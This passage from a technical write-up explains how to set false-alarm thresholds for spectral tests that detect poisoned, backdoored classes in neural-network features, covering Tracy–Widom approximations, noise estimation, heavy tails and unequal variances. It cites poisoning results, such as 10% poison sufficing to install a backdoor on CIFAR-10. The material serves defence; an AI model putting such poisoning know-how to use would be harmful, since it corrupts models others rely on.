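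At the 5% point, the gamma approximation is accurate to about one part in 10,000 of the tail probability. Further out, it understates the tail probability, by 1.67% at the 1% point and 4.96% at the 0.1% point, as Chiani reports. The resulting threshold is slightly too low, so the test raises slightly more false alarms than intended. For a defender who chooses a 1% false-alarm rate, the true rate is 1.02%, and correcting the error would change the threshold in the running example by less than 0.0001.

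### Very small false-alarm rates

A defender may need a much smaller α, for example when testing many classes at once. An absolute error that is negligible at α = 5% can be a large fraction of a smaller α. The table extends the running example to smaller values of α using the gamma approximation.

| Intended rate α | Upper point of F₁ | Threshold, 5,000 × 512 | Rate if the gamma formula sets the threshold |
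|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.023 | 1.7566 | 1.02 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.272 | 1.7656 | 1.05 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.359 | 1.7735 | 1.09 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.256 | 1.7872 | 1.13 in 1,000,000 |

Many defenders could live with an error of 13%. But it is easy to avoid, because the Airy approximation to the right tail improves as α falls. To use it, the defender solves

∫ₛ^∞ Ai(x) dx = 2α

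for s. The terms that this equation leaves out are of order α², so their share of the tail probability shrinks along with α. The gamma approximation has the opposite behaviour, because Chiani fitted it to the moments of F₁, and these depend mostly on the middle of the distribution.

Even if F₁ is computed exactly, the false-alarm rate for a finite data set differs from the rate under the limit law. Based on Bornemann's correction term, the difference is about 1% of the rate when α is 1 in 10,000 and about 4% when α is 1 in a million. The 4% is a rough estimate because higher-order terms could also matter that far into the tail.

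Chiani's algorithm computes the exact distribution of λ₁ at finite n and p, without taking a limit. The probability that λ₁ stays below x is the integral of the joint eigenvalue density over all ordered sets of eigenvalues below x. An identity due to de Bruijn turns that integral into the square root of a determinant. The matrix has min(n, p) rows and columns, plus one more of each when min(n, p) is odd. Recursive formulas compute its entries from incomplete gamma functions, with no numerical integration.

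On a desktop computer, Chiani's implementation took less than 0.1 seconds for 50 × 50 matrices, about 5 seconds for 200 × 200 and about 70 seconds for 500 × 500. An older method based on infinite series took hours for 50 × 50.

The running time depends mainly on the smaller dimension and grows with its cube, so 4,999 × 512 should take little more than a minute per evaluation. The defender enters m = 4,999 as the number of examples and x = mλ₁/σ² as the eigenvalue. To find a threshold, the defender starts from the Tracy–Widom value and adjusts it over a few evaluations. Some intermediate gamma functions at this size are far too large for double precision, so the program has to use logarithms or extended precision. A small tail probability also needs extra digits, because the algorithm returns a number very close to 1 and the tail probability is its difference from 1.

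For a single suspicious class at α = 1 in a million, the exact algorithm is the best choice if the smaller dimension is at most a few hundred. With 4,096 features, one evaluation would take roughly 11 hours at the same speed, so the Tracy–Widom threshold from the Airy equation is more practical. The first correction term is also smaller at that size, since h falls to 0.0023. All of these methods, including the exact algorithm, assume Gaussian white noise.

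Simulation works well for moderate false-alarm rates. Bornemann samples λ₁ from random tridiagonal matrices that Dumitriu and Edelman designed to have the same eigenvalue distribution as white noise. For a 4,999 × 512 matrix, one draw then needs 1,023 random numbers instead of about 2.6 million. But estimating a rate of 1 in a million to within 10% would take about 100 million draws.

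## Estimating the noise level

The thresholds so far assume that the defender knows σ², but in practice the defender has to estimate it from the features. The threshold is σ²(μ + τs_α), so a 1% error in σ² moves it by 1%. In the running example the threshold is about 241 Tracy–Widom units, so it moves by 2.4 units. If the estimate is 1% too low, the threshold for 5% false alarms falls from 1.749 to 1.732, and about 55% of clean classes exceed it. About 25% of clean classes exceed the threshold for 1% false alarms. If the estimate is 1% too high, the 5% rate falls to less than 0.1%, and the test misses weak signals.

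Larger data sets are more sensitive, because the Tracy–Widom unit shrinks while the centre stays where it is.

| Examples × features | Threshold shift from a 1% error in σ² (Tracy–Widom units) | False alarms at a nominal 5% if σ² is 1% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 500 × 512 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 5,000 × 512 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 5,000 × 4,096 | 4.4 | 97% |

The sample variance of a single feature is far too noisy an estimate of the noise level. With 5,000 examples, its standard error is 2%, or nearly five Tracy–Widom units, so the defender needs to pool all the features.

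### Dividing by the average eigenvalue

The trace of S is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. Dividing it by p gives the average variance T = tr(S)/p, an unbiased estimate of σ² under white noise. The usual remedy for an unknown noise level is to test the ratio

U = λ₁ / T

and report an outlier when U exceeds μ + τs_α. Multiplying every feature by the same constant leaves U unchanged, so σ² drops out. (Ratios of gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues avoid the noise level as well.)

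Power is another reason to prefer U. He and Xu (2017), in *Estimating tail probabilities of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the trace*, point out that when the alternative is a single direction of raised variance, and its position, its size and σ² are all unknown, the likelihood-ratio statistic is an increasing function of U. They divide the trace by the smaller of n and p, so their ratio differs from U by a constant factor when a layer has more features than examples.

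The ratio has the same Tracy–Widom limit as λ₁ because T fluctuates much less than λ₁ does. T is the average of the squares of mp independent normal variables, where m = n − 1, so its relative standard deviation is √(2/(mp)). In the running example this is 0.088%, or 0.21 Tracy–Widom units, compared with a standard deviation of 1.27 units for λ₁. If n and p grow together, the fluctuations of T shrink like 1/n, while those of λ₁ shrink only like n^(−2/3), so dividing by T gives the same limiting distribution as dividing by the true σ².

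### Nadler's correction for small p

The limit can be a poor guide when p is small. Nadler (2011), in *On the distribution of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the trace*, explains the error and gives a formula for it. Write δ for the standard deviation of T in Tracy–Widom units:

δ² = (2/(mp)) · (μ/τ)².

Under white noise, the ratio U = λ₁/T is independent of T. In Tracy–Widom units, λ₁ is therefore approximately U plus an independent normal variable with standard deviation δ. F₁ describes λ₁, including this extra scatter, so U is less spread out than F₁ and crosses a high threshold less often than intended.

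Nadler removes the extra scatter with a Fourier transform and keeps the leading term:

P(U > μ + τs) ≈ 1 − F₁(s) + ½δ² F₁″(s).

The second derivative F₁″ is negative in the right tail, so the last term lowers the probability. For large n and p, δ² is close to 2(1 + √γ)^(4/3) p^(−2/3). It is about 0.60 for 100 examples with 10 features each and 0.045 in the running example.

Nadler checked the formula on 5 million simulated white-noise data sets, each with 100 examples and 10 features. The table gives the share that exceeded each threshold.

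| Intended rate | λ₁ with σ² known | U with the F₁ threshold | U with the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.69% | 6.00% | 9.37% |
| 5% | 4.79% | 2.43% | 4.70% |
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.31% | 1.04% |

When σ² is known, the Tracy–Widom law is accurate even for ten features. Nearly all the error comes from dividing by T, and this error always makes the test too cautious. At the 1% level, correcting for it lowers the cut-off from 2.02 to 1.43 Tracy–Widom units.

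Nadler estimates that complex data need about 200 features for the last term to fall below a tenth of a 5% false-alarm rate. The same calculation with F₁ gives about 65 features for real data. In the running example, the formula gives false-alarm rates of 4.8%, 0.94% and 0.092% for nominal rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. A defender with a layer of several hundred features can use the ordinary F₁ thresholds for U with very little loss.

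The theorem behind the formula assumes that the distribution of U is smooth and that the derivatives of the distribution of λ₁ converge along with the distribution itself. Nadler outlines a proof of the second assumption for complex data and conjectures it for real data such as network features, where the support comes from simulation. Nadler also distributes a Matlab function that computes the corrected threshold. The formula printed beside the code gives the correction the opposite sign from the paper, and only the paper's sign agrees with the simulations.

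### Very small false-alarm rates

The corrected formula becomes inaccurate far out in the tail. He and Xu compared it with simulation for 100 examples with 10 features each. The table shows how many white-noise data sets per million have a U above a given value.

| Value of U | He and Xu's estimate | F₁ | F₁ with Nadler's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 24,400 | 50,700 | 25,800 |
| 1.95 | 1,020 | 4,370 | 390 |
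| 2.10 | 24 | 207 | −75 |

At 2.10 the uncorrected law overstates the probability more than eightfold, and the corrected one gives a negative number because F₁″ shrinks more slowly than the tail probability, so the correction eventually exceeds it. How soon this happens depends on δ. In the running example, the correction is only about 15% of the tail probability when that probability is one in a million, so the formula is still usable there.

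For narrow layers, He and Xu's method is more reliable. It is a form of importance sampling, which simulates from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then weights each draw to correct for the change in distribution. Estimating the probability that U exceeds x takes three steps for each draw.

1. Simulate the p − 1 smaller eigenvalues as if they came from white noise with one feature and one example fewer, using a small bidiagonal matrix instead of a full data table.
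2. Add their sum A, and compute xA/(p − x), the value λ₁ must exceed for U to pass x. Draw λ₁ from an exponential distribution that starts at this value, or at the second eigenvalue if that is larger.
3. Weight the draw by the true joint density of the eigenvalues divided by the density that produced it.

The average of the weights is an unbiased estimate of the false-alarm rate α at x. Every draw lands beyond the threshold, so every draw contributes to the estimate. In plain simulation, the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy grows like 1/α. He and Xu prove that with their method this number grows more slowly than any power of 1/α, provided x lies above the bulk edge.

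In their experiments, plain simulation would have needed about 430 times as many draws to match the method's accuracy for 100 × 10 data at x = 2.10, and about 13,000 times as many for 1,000 × 50 data at x = 1.62. Both methods take about the same time per draw if they both use the small matrices. With 10,000 draws, the method's standard error was typically 5–15% of the probability in these far-tail cases. This is accurate enough to set a threshold, because a 10% error in a very small α changes the threshold by a small fraction of a Tracy–Widom unit.

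### How real outliers inflate the trace

The trace is an unbiased estimate of σ² only if the class has no outliers. A spike of size ℓ adds (ℓ − 1)σ² to the sum of the population eigenvalues, which raises the expected value of T by a fraction (ℓ − 1)/p. The test's threshold is then too high.

A single spike in a wide layer barely makes itself harder to detect. The poisoned group in the earlier example has ℓ = 2.19 and raises T by 0.23%, which moves the 5% threshold from 1.749 to 1.753. The group's eigenvalue is near 2.38, still above the threshold.

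Larger outliers from other causes are a more serious problem. Suppose the clean class varies strongly along ten directions, such as pose or background, each with 30 times the noise variance. These directions raise T by 57%, which raises the threshold to 2.74. The test then reports an outlier only because of the ten clean directions. If the defender goes on to test the eleventh eigenvalue, which comes from the poisoned group, its value of 2.38 falls below the threshold. The defender has to remove the ten large eigenvalues from the noise estimate before testing the eleventh.

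### Testing one eigenvalue after another

Engineers who count the radio sources reaching an array of antennas have the same problem, because each source adds one large eigenvalue to the covariance of the recordings. In 2009 Kritchman and Nadler, in *Non-Parametric Detection of the Number of Signals*, proposed a sequence of tests. Yi, in *RMT Estimator with Adaptive Decision Criteria for Estimating the Number of Signals*, restates the procedure, which starts at k = 1:

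1. Treat the top k eigenvalues as outliers and the other p − k as noise, and estimate the noise level σ̂² on that assumption.
2. Compare λₖ with σ̂²(μ + τs_α), where μ and τ are the constants for p − k features.
3. If λₖ is larger, count it as an outlier, increase k by one and repeat. Otherwise stop and report k − 1 outliers.

Testing eigenvalues in sequence does not raise the false-alarm rate for a clean white-noise class, because the second test runs only if the first has already given a false alarm. If there are K real outliers, the test of the next eigenvalue is safe because, as Ma explains, eigenvalue K + 1 tends to be no larger than the top eigenvalue of pure noise with p − K features. A p-value from F₁ is therefore, if anything, too large. In practice the noise level is estimated, so the guarantee holds only approximately. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) suggest α = 0.1% on the page that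 carries their code, *Rank Estimation in Linear Mixture Models*.

Averaging the remaining p − k eigenvalues in step 1 underestimates the noise level. An outlier's sample eigenvalue includes some noise as well as signal, because the top eigenvector tilts towards directions where the sample variance is large by chance. In the poison example, the population variance along the shifted direction is 2.19 and the sample eigenvalue is about 2.38. The difference of about 0.19 is noise, and removing the whole eigenvalue leaves it out of the estimate.

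*Determining the number of components in a factor model from limited noisy data* (Kritchman and Nadler, 2008) shows that with a single outlier, the average of the remaining eigenvalues underestimates the noise level by a fraction of at least 1/n. This is negligible with n = 5,000 examples. But each outlier adds a similar amount, so with 50 of them the estimate would be about 1% too low, the size of error that raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 55%.

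Their correction puts the missing noise back. Let ρⱼ be the population variance along the j-th outlier's direction. The noise estimate becomes

σ̂² = [ Σ_{j>k} λⱼ + Σ_{j≤k} (λⱼ − ρⱼ) ] / (p − k),

and each ρⱼ solves

ρⱼ² − ρⱼ [ λⱼ + (1 − (p − k)/n) σ̂² ] + λⱼ σ̂² = 0.

The quadratic comes from solving the large-sample formula for a spike's sample eigenvalue for the population value. The two equations depend on each other, so the algorithm starts from the plain average of the remaining eigenvalues and alternates between the equations until the values settle. The quadratic has real solutions only if λⱼ lies outside the bulk. An eigenvalue inside the bulk would not pass the test at any usual α, so the procedure can stop when it reaches one.

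In simulations, Kritchman and Nadler (2008) found that the method performed as well as its rivals under a wide range of conditions, and often better. The rivals were an F-test that chemists use to count the compounds in a mixture, a modified version of that test, and an earlier method based on random matrix theory. The 2009 paper reports, from theory and simulation, that the method also beats the minimum description length criterion, a standard rule that weighs a model's fit against its number of components. Both papers assume Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, and the 2008 paper leaves unequal variances to future work. Clean network features often have no single noise level to estimate.

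Yi objects that the procedure finds too few outliers in small samples. Each much stronger outlier lowers a weaker outlier's sample eigenvalue by roughly ρ/n, where ρ is the variance along the weaker direction. The threshold doesn't account for this, so a weak signal can drop below it. Yi proposes a test that allows for the shift and reports that it outperforms the original procedure in every simulated case. For a poison detector with thousands of examples, the effect is small. In the example with ten strong clean directions, the poisoned eigenvalue moves down by about 0.005, or 0.65 Tracy–Widom units, and it is more than 80 units above the centre. The objection matters more for signals that barely clear the threshold.

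### The exam scores, step by step

Ma's exam data, the marks of 88 students in five subjects, show how much the noise estimate matters when few features remain. Ma uses a simpler version of the sequence, in which the noise level at each step is the average of the eigenvalues not yet removed, including the one under test. The statistic is therefore the trace ratio U for the remaining eigenvalues.

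| Eigenvalue tested | Eigenvalues averaged for the noise level | Tracy–Widom units above the centre | p-value from F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 14.59 | below 0.000001 |
| 2nd | 4 | 4.32 | 0.00011 |
| 3rd | 3 | 0.45 | 0.0996 |
| 4th | 2 | 1.49 | 0.0235 |

At the 5% level, the sequence of tests stops at the third eigenvalue, giving two outliers. The fourth eigenvalue has a smaller p-value than the third, which is odd if the last three are all noise.

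Part of the explanation is the small-p error that Nadler described. For the third eigenvalue, his correction lowers the p-value from 0.0996 to about 0.04, enough to change the verdict, although a formula derived for large p is only a rough guide with three features. For the fourth eigenvalue, the correction gives a negative number. But with two features the null distribution of U has a simple exact form, and the p-value is

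[U(2 − U)]^((m − 1)/2).

Here m = 87 and U = 1.449, which gives about 0.00006 instead of 0.0235. This calculation treats the last two eigenvalues as a separate pair from white noise and ignores the three before them, but that simplification is unlikely to explain a factor of nearly 400. The last two eigenvalues almost certainly do not come from noise of equal variance, and the procedure stopped at two outliers more because of the approximation than because of the marks.

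## When clean features break the assumptions

The features of a trained network may not fit the white-noise model, which assumes that the entries are Gaussian, that all p features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Non-Gaussian entries often do no harm, but if the variances of the features differ by as little as 10%, nearly every clean class can trigger a false alarm.

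### Heavy-tailed features

The Tracy–Widom law does not require Gaussian features. Suppose the entries of the data table are independent draws x from some other distribution with mean zero and variance one. Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, proved that λ₁ follows the same law, with the same centre and scale, if and only if

s⁴ · P(|x| ≥ s) → 0 as s → ∞.

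This condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. Ding and Yang construct a distribution that meets it but has an infinite fourth moment.

A rough count explains the fourth power. A single extreme value b in one feature of one example acts like a poisoned group of size one with a shift of length b. The spike formula gives ℓ ≈ 1 + b²/n, which exceeds the critical size 1 + √γ when b² > n√γ. In the running example, b has to exceed 40 standard deviations. The table has np entries, so the expected number beyond b is np · P(|x| ≥ b). When b grows like √n and p grows like n, this number is proportional to b⁴ · P(|x| ≥ b), the quantity in the condition. If it does not tend to zero, a clean class can contain such an entry however large the class is.

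The condition describes the large-matrix limit, and 5,000 examples may be far from it. The table shows how often a clean class of 5,000 examples with 512 features each contains an entry beyond 40 standard deviations, if the features are independent Student t variables. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a standardised variable.

| Distribution of each feature | Kurtosis | Clean classes with an entry beyond 40 standard deviations |
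|---|---|---|
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | infinite | 78% |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 12% |
| Student t, 6 degrees of freedom | 6 | 1.2% |
| Student t, 8 degrees of freedom | 4.5 | 0.01% |
| Gaussian | 3 | practically none |

Only the distribution with 4 degrees of freedom violates Ding and Yang's condition. With 5 degrees of freedom, the Tracy–Widom law is the correct limit, but a test designed for a 1% false-alarm rate would have a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The excess shrinks only like n^(−1/2) when n and p grow together, so four times as many examples and features would halve it.

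For still heavier tails a different law takes over. Suppose P(|x| > s) falls like s^(−k). Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, extended a theorem that Soshnikov had proved for k below 2 to every k below 4. They showed that nλ₁ behaves like the square of the largest entry in the table. Let b now be the level that one entry in np exceeds on average. Then

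P(nλ₁ / b² ≤ x) → exp(−x^(−k/2)),

which is a Fréchet law. For k = 3 its upper 1% point is 17 times its median. Under F₁ in the running example, the upper 1% point of λ₁ is only 1.4% above the median. The eigenvalue also grows without bound as the data set grows, so no threshold near the bulk edge can control the false-alarm rate.

This failure can be recognised from the eigenvectors. Heiny and Mikosch (2016), in *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates*, proved that when the fourth moment is infinite, only the diagonal of the covariance matrix matters for the largest eigenvalues, and the top eigenvectors lie close to the coordinate axes. The top eigenvector therefore has almost all its weight on a single feature. A single example also supplies much of the variance. If one entry in the running example is 71 standard deviations from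 the mean, its example accounts for about 45% of the sum of the outlier scores. In white noise the highest-scoring example accounts for about 0.3%, and a poisoned group's share is spread over all its members.

### Unequal variances and correlations

The features of a trained layer have different variances and are correlated. For Gaussian data, correlation can be treated as a case of unequal variances, because a rotation turns correlated features into uncorrelated ones with unequal variances. The eigenvalues of the population covariance are denoted a₁ ≥ … ≥ aₚ.

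El Karoui proved in 2007, for complex Gaussian data, that the Tracy–Widom law survives in this setting with a different centre and scale. Later work extended this to real and non-Gaussian data, and Ding and Yang's tail condition also holds for features with unequal variances. Chen and Lyu (2026), in *Tracy-Widom law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic form concentration*, give the constants in a compact form. Define

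g(u) = −1/u + (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ / (1 + aⱼu)

and find the point u₊ between −1/a₁ and 0 where the slope of g is zero. The centre is g(u₊), and the Tracy–Widom unit is (g″(u₊)/2)^(1/3) n^(−2/3). For white noise of unit variance, u₊ = −1/(1 + √γ), and the centre is the familiar (1 + √γ)².

The table applies these formulas to 5,000 examples with 512 features each. Half the features have one variance and half have another, and the average variance is 1 in every row.

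| Variances of the two halves | Centre | Unit | Threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.742 | 0.0072 | 1.757 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.790 | 0.0078 | 1.806 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.291 | 0.0110 | 2.313 |

When the variances are 0.9 and 1.1, the white-noise threshold of 1.757 is more than four units below the true centre, so over 99% of clean classes exceed it. Dividing λ₁ by the average eigenvalue does not help, because that average is 1 in every row.

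A defender who knew the population eigenvalues could use the corrected threshold. In practice the defender has only the sample eigenvalues, which sampling noise has spread out, so the defender has to estimate the correction from the data in another way.

The formulas also require a regular edge, meaning that 1 + a₁u₊ must stay well above zero, or equivalently that a₁ must be clearly smaller than −1/u₊. If the rest of the spectrum is white noise, −1/u₊ is 1 + √γ, the critical spike size. A clean class with one strong direction, such as pose or lighting, can exceed this limit. Its top eigenvalue then separates from the bulk and has approximately Gaussian fluctuations around a position that depends on the strength of that direction.

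Regularity guarantees that the density of the bulk falls to zero like a square root at its edge. *Tracy-Widom distribution for heterogeneous Gram matrices with applications in signal detection* (Ding and Yang, 2020) reports a general belief that the Tracy–Widom law cannot appear without this shape. For example, a density that falls to zero like a cube root leads to a different law. The paper's theorem allows every entry of the data table to have its own variance, so the noise can differ across examples as well as features. The entries must still be independent, and no small set of features or examples may stand out from the rest.

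### Dependence beyond correlation

Most of these theorems assume that features are linear mixtures of independent variables. A network computes its features with nonlinear functions, so two features can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Chen and Lyu replace independence between features with a condition on quadratic forms. For a centred feature vector x with covariance Σ and any fixed symmetric matrix A, xᵀAx must stay close to its mean, tr(ΣA). The typical deviation may be at most a constant times ‖A‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The same bound must hold for all higher moments, with constants that do not grow with p.

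Gaussian vectors meet this condition, as do vectors with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is a concave function). An earlier theorem for log-concave data also required the distribution to stay the same when the sign of any feature was flipped, but Chen and Lyu remove that requirement. Examples may have different distributions, including different fourth moments, provided they share a mean and a covariance matrix. The examples must be independent, the edge must be regular, and γ must not tend to 1. The preprint is new, and Chen and Lyu state that they used GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in parts of the work, including technical derivations, and reviewed the results themselves.

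If A is the identity matrix, xᵀAx is the squared length of the feature vector, and the condition requires its deviations from the average to be at most of order √p. In white noise with 512 features, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 6% of its average. If some examples activate the whole layer more strongly than others, the squared length varies by a percentage that does not shrink as the layer gets wider, and the condition fails.

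### Examples of very different length

A simple model of varying activation multiplies each white-noise vector by its own random factor:

xᵢ = √wᵢ · zᵢ,

where zᵢ is white noise and wᵢ is positive with mean 1. The features are uncorrelated, but they share the factor wᵢ. The elliptical distributions, which statisticians use for heavy-tailed data, have nearly the same form. They replace zᵢ with a uniformly random direction and then apply a linear map.

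A single long example can produce an outlier. An example of squared length R² adds R²/n to the variance along its own direction, which creates a separate eigenvalue when R² > n(γ + √γ). In the running example, this threshold is 2,112 and the average squared length is 512, so an example about twice as long as usual is enough. With 4,096 features, an example 1.45 times as long as usual is enough.

The effect is easy to miss because the individual features can look well behaved. Suppose every feature follows a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a kurtosis of only 4. If the features are independent, the chance of an entry beyond 40 standard deviations is about two in a million per class. If they share one random scale factor per example, as in the multivariate t distribution, about 16 of the 5,000 examples have feature vectors more than twice the usual length. A histogram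 of any single feature would look the same in both cases.

In *Extreme eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices under generalized elliptical models with applications*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2023) worked out which law replaces Tracy–Widom when the factors vary.

- If the factors have no upper limit, λ₁ is proportional to the largest of them. It follows a Fréchet law if their tail falls like a power and a Gumbel law if it falls exponentially. λ₁ grows without bound even when the population covariance has no spike, so a real spike has to grow too before anyone can detect it.
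- If the factors have an upper limit but very few come close to it, the outcome depends on n/p. When n/p is large, λ₁ again follows the largest factor, with a Weibull law. When n/p is small, all the factors influence λ₁ and it is approximately Gaussian.
- If the factors have an upper limit and enough of them come close to it, λ₁ is the sum of a Tracy–Widom part and a Gaussian part.

*Multiplier bootstrap and edge phase transitions of high-dimensional covariance matrices* (Xie, 2026) finds the same division when random factors scale examples with a general covariance matrix.

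Suppose wᵢ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, so lengths range from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the usual length. In the running example, the bulk edge moves from 1.742 to 1.786. The fluctuations have a Tracy–Widom part with a standard deviation of about 0.010 and a Gaussian part with a standard deviation of about 0.007. More than 90% of clean classes then exceed the white-noise threshold for 1% false alarms.

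The Gaussian part arises because the edge depends on which factors the sample happens to contain. Ding and Xie (2023), in *Tracy-Widom distribution for the edge eigenvalues of elliptical model*, compute the edge from the realised factors instead of their distribution. Measured from that edge, λ₁ follows F₁ again, as long as the factors are bounded and the density has a square-root edge. Wen and Zhou (2019), in *Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue of high-dimensional covariance matrices*, proved the Tracy–Widom limit for a class of elliptical distributions, but under assumptions that, as Ding and Xie point out, make the factors almost constant.

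All these theorems assume independent examples. If a data set contains every image twice, its 5,000 rows contain only as much information as 2,500, and the bulk edge for 512 white-noise features rises from 1.742 to 2.11. Near-duplicates in scraped data and augmented copies of the same image have a similar but milder effect. Training also makes the features dependent when a defender examines the training set, because the network's weights depend on every example in it.

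### Clean classes in a real network

Tran and colleagues published the three largest singular values for two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with and without poison.

| Examples | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds with poisoned aeroplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats, clean | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats with poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The paper's text describes these numbers as singular values of the centred data matrix, whose squares divided by n − 1 are the eigenvalues of S. The caption instead describes them as singular values of the covariance matrix, which are the eigenvalues themselves.

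The reported shift in the class mean helps to decide between the two. It equals ε‖Δ‖, so the poison adds variance along Δ equal to (1 − ε)/ε times the squared shift. For the cats the shift was 7.343. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, the poison adds about 539, and the top eigenvalue must be at least that large.

- If the numbers describe the data matrix, the top eigenvalue is 207 for the clean cats and 645 for the poisoned class. The mixture formula allows anything from 539 to about 727, even before counting the spread within the poisoned group, so 645 fits.
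- If they describe the covariance matrix, the top eigenvalue of the poisoned class is 1,884. The poisoned group would then need a variance of about 4,600 along the top direction, more than four times the largest variance in the clean class.

The data-matrix reading is more likely, because Tran and colleagues report that 10% poison was enough to install the backdoor in these two examples and 5% was not. The covariance reading would fit if there were 250 poisoned images.

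On that reading, the top eigenvalue is 285 for the clean birds and 207 for the clean cats, a difference of 38%. On the covariance reading, the difference is 17%. With 5,000 examples, the Tracy–Widom unit is 0.4% of the edge for 512 features, and between 0.2% and 0.7% for any width from 64 to 4,096. At 512 features, the two clean classes are therefore about 90 units apart on the first reading and about 40 on the covariance reading.

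Different noise levels in the two classes could explain part of this gap, and dividing by the average eigenvalue would remove that part. But the relative spacing of the eigenvalues within a class does not depend on the noise level. In white noise, λ₁ is on average about two Tracy–Widom units above λ₂, which is less than 1.5% at any of these widths. λ₁ exceeds λ₂ by 15% for the clean birds and 30% for the clean cats, or by 7% and 14% on the covariance reading. Neither class looks like white noise, and a white-noise test would almost certainly raise an alarm on both.

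The poison is still visible against this background. It adds one new direction at the top and moves the clean ones down a place. After poisoning, the second and third singular values of the birds (1,207 and 1,130) are close to the first and second before it (1,194 and 1,116), and the cats show the same pattern. If the reported values are singular values of the data matrix, poisoning raises the top eigenvalue by a factor of 1.7 for the birds and 3.1 for the cats, compared with a factor of 1.4 between the two clean classes. This favours comparing a class with other clean classes rather than with white noise, but two classes are too few to show how far clean top eigenvalues can range.

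Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one pet class to see whether more variation among clean examples would hide the poison. In 16 runs, with poisoned images either entering or leaving the merged class, removal left at most 6 poisoned images. They did not report the spectrum of a clean merged class, so the experiment gives little evidence about false alarms.

### Checking the null model

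A defender can test the white-noise model on the same features before relying on its threshold. The table lists the expected values for white noise with 5,000 examples and 512 features, after subtracting the class mean.

| Quantity | White-noise value | Possible cause of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the bulk, divided by the average eigenvalue | about 1.74 | unequal variances, correlations or varying lengths |
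| Average squared eigenvalue, divided by the square of the average eigenvalue | 1.102 ± 0.0004 | the same |
| Squared length of the longest example, divided by the average | about 1.24 | a factor shared by all features of an example |
| Kurtosis of each feature | 3 ± 0.07 | heavy tails or rarely active units |
| Share of the highest-scoring example in the sum of outlier scores | about 0.3% | one extreme example |

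The usual first check is to plot a histogram of the eigenvalues and overlay the Marchenko–Pastur curve, scaled to the average eigenvalue. Strong correlations show up clearly as a long upper tail or a row of isolated eigenvalues, but small departures are easy to miss. With feature variances of 0.9 and 1.1, the bulk edge moves by 0.048, less than 4% of the width of the bulk. This shift is hard to see in a plot, but it ruins the false-alarm rate.

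The average squared eigenvalue is much more sensitive because it pools all 512 eigenvalues. For white noise of unit variance, its expected value is close to 1 + γ, and unequal feature variances raise it by the variance of those variances. Feature variances of 0.9 and 1.1 add 0.01, which is 25 standard deviations. Poison also raises the average, but the group of 250 in the earlier example, with a spike of 2.19, adds only about 0.003. A much larger excess suggests either a stronger spike or a problem with the whole bulk, and the histogram can show which.

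Example lengths need their own check because the kurtosis of single features doesn't reveal a factor shared across them. The defender computes the squared length of each centred feature vector and compares the spread with the 6% expected from white noise. Unequal variances aⱼ raise the expected spread to √(2Σaⱼ²)/Σaⱼ, so they may explain a modest excess, just as they may explain a high average squared eigenvalue. An example with four times the average squared length can create an outlier eigenvalue alone, so the defender should look at it before suspecting a group.

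High kurtosis is common in layers with rectified units, which output zero unless their input is positive. A unit that is active at a fixed level on 1% of the examples has a kurtosis of about 98. Its values are bounded, so Ding and Yang's condition holds, but convergence to the Tracy–Widom law can be slow with so few active examples. In a layer with many such units, the Tracy–Widom threshold may give the wrong false-alarm rate at 5,000 examples even if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

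## Thresholds calibrated from the data

A class that fails the white-noise checks still has a bulk edge and usually a Tracy–Widom unit, but both depend on population eigenvalues the defender does not know. Some tests cancel the unknown quantities. Others estimate them by shuffling or reweighting the suspect data, or measure them on data the defender trusts.

### Ratios of eigenvalue gaps

Near a regular edge E, the leading eigenvalues of a class without outliers behave like

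λᵢ ≈ E + τζᵢ,

where τ is the Tracy–Widom unit and ζ₁ > ζ₂ > … are random numbers whose joint distribution is the same for every such class. Subtracting one eigenvalue from the next removes E, and dividing one gap by another removes τ. The ratio

(λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₃)

therefore has the same null distribution whatever the clean covariance is, and the defender can simulate that distribution with white noise.

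Onatski (2009), in *Testing Hypotheses About the Number of Factors in Large Factor Models*, introduced this idea to count the common factors that drive many economic time series. The eigenvalues there come from an estimate of the spectral density matrix, which describes how the series move together at one chosen frequency. Ding and Yang, in their 2020 paper on heterogeneous noise, apply the ratio to an ordinary data table. The null hypothesis is that the data have r₀ outliers, and the alternative is that they have more. The statistic is

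R = max over r₀ < i ≤ r* of (λᵢ − λᵢ₊₁) / (λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ₊₂).

The defender chooses r*, the largest number of outliers the data could plausibly have, before looking at the eigenvalues. Without this limit the maximum would run over hundreds of ratios, and some of them would be large by chance. With a limit that is too low, the test never looks at the gap between the last outlier and the bulk. Ding and Yang also propose a statistic that uses only two gaps,

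R′ = (λ_{r₀+1} − λ_{r₀+2}) / (λ_{r*+1} − λ_{r*+2}),

for signals of different strengths. If the data have more than r* outliers, the denominator of R′ can be a gap between two outliers, which is usually large, and the test misses the signal.

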